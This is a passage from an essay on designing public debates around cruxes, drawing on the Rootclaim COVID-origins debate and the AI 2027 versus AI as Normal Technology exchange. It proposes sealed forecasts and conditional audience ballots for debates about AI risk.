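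Wilf objected mainly to how the judges had handled extreme odds. He thought Miller's one in 10,000 ignored the chance that Miller's own reasoning was wrong, which is the point Ord and colleagues made about safety reports. Wilf had tried to allow for such errors in his own figures. He could have argued that nature had a one in a million chance of producing an unusual feature of the virus's genome, but he gave it a factor of only 20. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he complained that the judges had in effect averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones, which was bound to favour Miller.

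He was right that one in 10,000 is too extreme. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Miller's reasoning about the market is badly wrong, and that in that case a leak would have a one in ten chance of appearing there first. The overall chance rises to about one in 900, which makes the evidence eleven times weaker but still strong. Wilf needed specific evidence about markets, as well as a general warning about overconfidence, to make it negligible. Alexander adds that general humility can go too far. Someone who lists 100 strange ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and is only 99% sure that each won't happen, will conclude that the sun has a 36% chance of rising.

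Wilf's more specific evidence came from countries that had eliminated Covid-19 and then suffered new outbreaks. Several of these outbreaks began in seafood markets, even though nobody thought that animals had started them. Miller replied that infected imported food had brought the virus to those markets, an explanation that didn't apply to a laboratory leak. Wilf also thought that a natural outbreak had less than a 10% chance of starting at the Huanan market, which would make the early cluster there weaker evidence for a natural origin.

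After discussing the market evidence with Wilf, Alexander reduced the weight he gave it from 10,000 to 1 to 500 to 1. He divided by four because a natural outbreak could have started elsewhere in Wuhan, and by five as a rough allowance for error, given how strongly Wilf disagreed. In a reply quoted in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Rootclaim said the case for natural origin rests on the market alone, and calculated that without it Alexander's own figures would give 94% for a laboratory leak. The two sides had found a shared crux and knew roughly how much it mattered, but they couldn't agree on how to evaluate it.

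Miller also committed the multiple stage fallacy. On one slide he multiplied about 20 unlikely steps, which made a laboratory origin look almost impossible, although scientists who make one unusual choice in designing a virus may well make another. Alexander compared calculations by the two debaters, the two judges and two spectators, and found that they differed by 23 orders of magnitude. The judges put little weight on such calculations. One doubted that they were an appropriate way to estimate the odds, and had included one only because it seemed fair after criticizing Rootclaim's.

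Wilf also thought the format had rewarded Miller's memory and quick thinking, and asked for future debates to be in writing, with more chances to learn what the judges were thinking. Alexander sympathized but doubted that either change would have reversed the result. Miller declined a rematch.

The origin of the virus is still in dispute. The judges decided who got the money, but no later discovery has forced either man to concede, and both sides have since found evidence that they think supports them. In *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, Fairfield and Charman try to locate the remaining disagreement by separating the beliefs people formed from earlier epidemics and the weight they give to evidence about this one. Wilf and Miller could have started with this separation, since two people who agree about either part can leave it out of the debate.

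### What the dispute about AI lacks

In the nuclear and collider cases, physicists could assume the worst about much of what they didn't know and still show that the catastrophe wouldn't happen. Nobody has managed this for AI. Catastrophe follows if we assume the worst about what a superintelligent AI would want and could do, but not if we assume the best, and people disagree about which assumptions to make.

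Physicists also had evidence from dense stars, which have been absorbing cosmic rays for longer than the Earth has existed and which both sides could observe. The nearest equivalent for AI is what happened to other species when humans arrived, but the sceptics in the 2023 project didn't accept this as a good comparison.

Nitrogen nuclei react the same way now as they did in 1945, but AI systems change every few months, so a reassuring test of this year's models may not apply to next year's. The risk from AI also depends on what companies and governments decide to do, which no calculation about the technology can settle.

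Mirror bacteria are the closest of the four cases to AI because the dangerous thing doesn't exist yet, the decisive experiment would be dangerous, and some of the people best placed to judge the risk had hoped to build it. But biologists can mostly agree on what would have to be true for mirror bacteria to be dangerous, while people who worry about AI have several different cruxes. Scientists could also recommend giving up mirror bacteria while they were still unsure, because little would be lost. Companies and their customers would lose a great deal by giving up more capable AI, so they can reasonably ask for better evidence.

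AI risk is more like the origin of Covid-19 in how its evidence adds up. There are dozens of considerations, many of them connected, and people weigh them very differently. If two well-prepared opponents couldn't agree on where Covid-19 came from after three long sessions, we shouldn't expect a debate about AI to change the debaters' minds, though it may still help undecided people.

Ord and colleagues' formula matters for AI risk, but only for the most extreme estimates. Claire, the sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would need extraordinary confidence in her reasoning to defend that estimate. If she allowed a 1% chance that her reasoning was flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, her estimate would rise to one in 10,000. The same doubts would move a sceptic at 0.1% only to about 0.11%. To reach 25% this way, a sceptic would have to see at least a one in four chance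 that their reasoning was wrong, even if a mistake made catastrophe certain. The same objection applies to extreme confidence in doom. Someone at 99.99% who allowed a 1% chance of a flaw, and a 50% risk in that case, would have to come down to about 99.5%.

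## A format for a public debate built on cruxes

A debate built on cruxes replaces one broad motion with two to four narrower claims and records how the audience's opinion on each changes. Nobody appears to have staged such a debate, but people have tried many of its parts separately.

### Choosing between a factual and a policy motion

Organizers first have to decide whether the speakers will debate how likely a catastrophe is or what to do about it. People who disagree about the likelihood may still agree about policy. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Gus, a sceptic in the 2023 project on AI risk, who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

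Whether that is right depends on the policy. On a simple cost-benefit view, a policy is worthwhile if the risk, multiplied by the share of it that the policy removes and by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the policy's cost. The lowest risk that justifies the policy is therefore

threshold = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion and is considering two policies. All the numbers are invented.

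| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests for AI | $1 trillion | 20% | 0.5% |
| A long pause in AI development | $50 trillion | 50% | 10% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should both support the tests, so they have no practical reason to debate whose estimate is better. They should disagree about the pause. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose both policies, but would accept the tests if they cost less than $200 billion. The person at 25% should stop supporting the pause if they learn that it would remove less than a fifth of the risk.

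This rule leaves out how bad extinction would be, which people disagree about partly because some of them count future generations. It also leaves out any benefits of AI that a pause would delay. Either could be the crux of a policy debate.

Organizers can choose the motion by privately asking both speakers which policies they support and whether their answers would change if they accepted the other's risk estimate. If either speaker's answers would change, the size of the risk is worth debating. Otherwise, they should debate the policy's benefits or drawbacks. A motion such as "AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause" combines both questions, since someone could oppose it because they think the risk is low or because they think a pause wouldn't work.

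### Two camps that went looking for their cruxes

An exchange that began with two works published in April 2025 shows how hard the preparation can be. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI transforming the world within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread gradually, as electricity's did.

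*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply for the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that the usual obstacles stop mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander had picked out cruxes "quite different" from their own. They wrote that self-improvement isn't a crux for them because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them.

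Yet they also acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By the usual definition, that makes self-improvement a crux for them too, though perhaps a weak one. The two sides described their cruxes differently, but a moderator who had asked both for conditional forecasts would have found this shared one quickly.

In July 2025 members of both camps attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who belonged to neither team, then drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until they felt it represented them. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. For example, none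 of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid AI progress.

A debate between these people about transparency or audits would therefore be pointless, even though they disagree "wildly" about the long-term future. But both camps could be wrong where they agree, for example in expecting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

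The workshop looked for disagreements about the next few years, but better cruxes may exist in the present. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people hold very different views even about things they can observe now, such as how quickly others are adopting AI. Two debaters could settle that with a survey. The newsletter also repeats a prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander disputed this, but Narayanan and Kapoor read the response several times and couldn't work out exactly where the two sides disagreed. A written test would have helped, and the result might come soon, since AI forecasters have nearly caught up with professionals.

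### Before the event

About six weeks before the debate, each speaker privately sends the moderator an overall probability and a few pages of reasoning. Neither speaker sees the other's submission until the moderator has both, so neither can adjust their position to suit the opponent.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used sealed forecasts in this way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. Beforehand, twelve collaborators had given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents completed all the engineering. Because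 the forecasts were on record, nobody could later misstate what they had expected.

The same experiment shows why speakers also need to forecast what a result would mean. A reader of the Asterisk essay had asked the *AI 2027* team whether their timeline needs AI to match people at the creative parts of research, or whether automating 60% to 70% of the work would be enough. The agents in the experiment managed the engineering but showed poor judgement and gave up on promising ideas too early, which is close to the case the reader described. Without a conditional forecast from the *AI 2027* side, either camp can claim that the result supports its view. The experiment is part of CRUX, a project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project but isn't an author of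 the experiment.

Next, each speaker summarizes the other's case in writing and revises the summary until the other approves it. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has used a spoken version in its debates. According to a description quoted by Ethos Debate, a website about debating, the second speaker has to summarize the first speaker's argument to that person's satisfaction before replying. McQueen and Müller also suggest that the critic try defending the theory in talks or discussions, partly because this may lead the critic to new objections. These reports come from people who like the practice, and none of them compared debates with and without summaries, so we don't know how much the summaries help.

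The speakers and the moderator then draw up about ten candidate cruxes, including any points where the two written cases conflict. Each speaker estimates how likely each crux is to be true, and what the risk would be if it were true and if it were false. Participants in the 2023 project spent ten minutes on most questions, and at that rate each speaker would finish in under two hours.

The moderator uses those answers to choose two to four cruxes. Each speaker should have at least one that could change their view, and together the cruxes should explain as much of the gap between the speakers as possible. The list should be short because time runs out quickly. When Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on the Limitless Podcast, the hosts divided about 70 minutes into six topics, and the one on whether AI's risks are manageable or existential got less than eight minutes. If no candidate crux would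 change either speaker's view, the organizers should cancel the debate and publish what the two agree on.

Finally, the speakers agree on resolution criteria for each crux and define any word whose meaning they might otherwise argue about. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that the two AI researchers spent a significant part of an earlier debate on what "intelligence" means. Mitchell thought a machine that misunderstood what we really wanted shouldn't be called truly intelligent. They could have dropped the word and asked whether a machine able to run a company might still misread its instructions disastrously.

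Even a generous offer to change one's mind needs precise terms. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, and people could still argue about how many tasks the assistant must handle, how often it may fail and who should test it.

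### On stage

Each crux gets a segment of about 25 minutes. With three cruxes, two ballots and closing statements, the event lasts roughly two hours.

The moderator opens a segment by reading out the crux, its criteria and both speakers' forecasts. Each speaker gives a one-minute version of the approved summary of the other's case. They then talk without fixed turns, while the moderator keeps them on the crux. If one brings up something else, the moderator can ask, "If you're right about that, does your estimate for this question change?" If it doesn't, the point goes on a list for later.

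*Better debates* proposes giving the speakers more help. Assistants would check simple facts, find the exact wording of sources, and display a map of the claims and counterclaims on a large screen. Each speaker could also bring a "second", someone who knows the case well and can look things up or step in to make a point. Organizers could try all this at modest cost, but they should first test in rehearsal whether the screen helps the audience follow the argument or distracts them.

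The evidence for moderation is encouraging but limited. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations in a year and find them more productive than written rebuttals, because people can clear up misunderstandings as they arise. But they and their hosts edited those conversations before publishing them, which made it easier to ask stupid questions than it would be in front of a live audience.

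Each speaker closes by stating what they would now concede. They might give a new estimate for a crux, admit that they had no good answer to one argument, or repeat how much they will change their view if a crux comes true. McQueen and Müller expect their own procedure to produce some objections that expose real gaps in a theory and others that lead to better defences of it. Likewise, a speaker can concede one crux and hold firm on the next. Nobody seems to have tested whether public speakers would use such a closing statement honestly.

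### A ballot for each crux

The audience answers the same questions before the first segment and after the last. Suppose U is that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and C is that by the end of 2030 AI can carry out original AI research without human help. The ballot has three questions about C:

1. How likely is C?
2. Suppose it is 2031 and you have learned that C happened. How likely would you think U is?
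3. Suppose instead you have learned that C didn't happen. How likely would you think U is?

In this example, four audience members start with the same answers. They give C a 20% chance and put the risk at 20% if C happens and 5% if it doesn't, so their overall estimate of the risk is 8%. The table shows their answers after the debate. These numbers are also invented.

| | Chance of C | Risk if C | Risk if not C | Overall risk |
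|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 60% | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| Oscar | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Petra | 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Rafe | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8% |

A ballot with only the overall question would show that Nina, Oscar and Petra became equally more worried and that Rafe's estimate didn't change, but it wouldn't show why. Nina now thinks AI researchers are more likely to arrive soon, while Oscar thinks they would be more dangerous. Petra has become more worried about worlds where they don't arrive soon, so something other than this crux probably persuaded her. Rafe now thinks AI researchers are more likely to arrive soon but would be less dangerous. The formula that splits the gap between two people can also split one person's change, and it shows that the first of these changes added four percentage points to Rafe's overall estimate and the second subtracted four.

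Organizers have to do these calculations for each person before averaging. Suppose one voter gives C a 10% chance and puts the risk at 50% if C happens, while another gives C a 90% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it happens. Both see no risk otherwise. Their overall estimates are 5% and 9%, which average to 7%. Averaging their answers first would give 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%.

The ballot should also ask for the overall risk directly. If someone writes 30% but their other answers imply 8%, they have probably misunderstood a question. People should be able to enter very small probabilities, because broad ranges like those in the Harvard survey would hide most changes in a sceptic's estimate. The format must be the same both times, since the public has given far lower estimates when asked for odds than when asked for percentages.

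People who buy tickets for a debate about extinction aren't typical of the public. Organizers who want to learn about the public could copy deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people, give them balanced reading and time to question experts, and survey them again. Organizers could also have some ticket-holders fill in the second ballot before watching a recording of the debate. If this group's answers change as much as everyone else's, the debate didn't cause the change.

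### Afterwards

The organizers publish both speakers' forecasts, the criteria, the approved summaries and the audience's results. They also set a date to review each crux and name a reviewer. Sending the audience the ballot again after a month would show whether the changes in their answers lasted.

Some of the *AI 2027* authors already do part of this. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), they publish new forecasts and grade their old ones, concluding that events are moving about 70% to 90% as fast as they predicted. They chose the method and graded themselves, so a grader approved by both camps would be more convincing. The two camps also said in the joint essay that they were working on measures to help tell which camp's predicted future is arriving.

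At the review, the speakers should learn who was right about C and give a new overall estimate. If a speaker said their estimate would be 10% if C happened, but it is still 1% after C has happened, the audience can ask what else changed.

### Would speakers and audiences accept it?

Speakers may choose safe cruxes, for example by promising to change their minds dramatically after an event that is almost impossible. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and would move to 50% if C happened can't consistently give C more than a 0.2% chance, so they sound open-minded but don't expect to have to keep the promise. Choosing cruxes by their value of information makes this harder, and the organizers can also let each speaker nominate cruxes for the other. A speaker could still lie about how high they would put the risk if C were true. No rule can prevent that, but publishing the forecast makes the lie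 awkward to maintain once C has happened.

Conceding a point in public is also hard for someone with a book to sell or followers to keep, but it does happen. Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI", which matches top humans at virtually everything, moved from 2028 to 2030 within months of *AI 2027*'s publication, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo also accepted, in a podcast discussion with Narayanan or Kapoor, that his 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society had mostly pointed the wrong way. But in these cases events had exposed the errors, which is probably easier to accept than losing an argument on stage. Organizers can make conceding easier by having both speakers write down their concessions at the same time and reveal them together. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suggests that a shared map of the argument would also help, because everyone could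 see that conceding one point doesn't mean conceding the main question.

Some people come to a debate to see a contest. In a statement quoted in *How to debate* (2014), the Long Now Foundation rejects that aim and says the purpose of its debates is "public clarity and deep understanding". Organizers who need to sell more tickets can keep a contest but reward things they want speakers to do. For example, the audience could predict which speaker will forecast the cruxes better and return for the result, or each speaker could guess the other's conditional forecasts before the moderator reveals them. Most of the audience at the Munk Debate said they were open to changing their minds, so there may be some demand for this kind of debate, though people who say that might not want to sit through three segments on resolution criteria.

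Conditional questions may confuse people. The 2023 project asked its forecasters for their probability "conditional on this question resolving positively", which is clear to forecasters but probably not to many other people. Asking people to imagine that it is 2031 should be easier to follow, and should also remind them to consider what the news about C would tell them about the world, as well as what C would cause. The moderator could begin with a practice question, such as how likely a train is to be late if it snows and if it doesn't. A pilot with a few dozen people would show how often participants contradict themselves. If many do, the organizers should use fewer cruxes, because three already require nine answers before anyone gives an overall estimate.

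Finally, a list of cruxes can leave out how they combine. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Asking about each crux separately may not reveal this. Suppose two people both give each of two unrelated cruxes a 20% chance and have the following risk estimates, which are again invented.

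| | Neither happens | Only one happens | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| Second person | 2% | 2% | 32% |

On a ballot that covers each crux separately, they would give identical answers, 8% if the crux comes true and 2% if it doesn't, and the same overall estimate of 3.2%. Yet if both cruxes came true, one person's estimate of the risk would be four times the other's. The ballot therefore needs at least one more question, about the risk if all the cruxes come true together, and the speakers should answer it before anyone decides which cruxes to debate.
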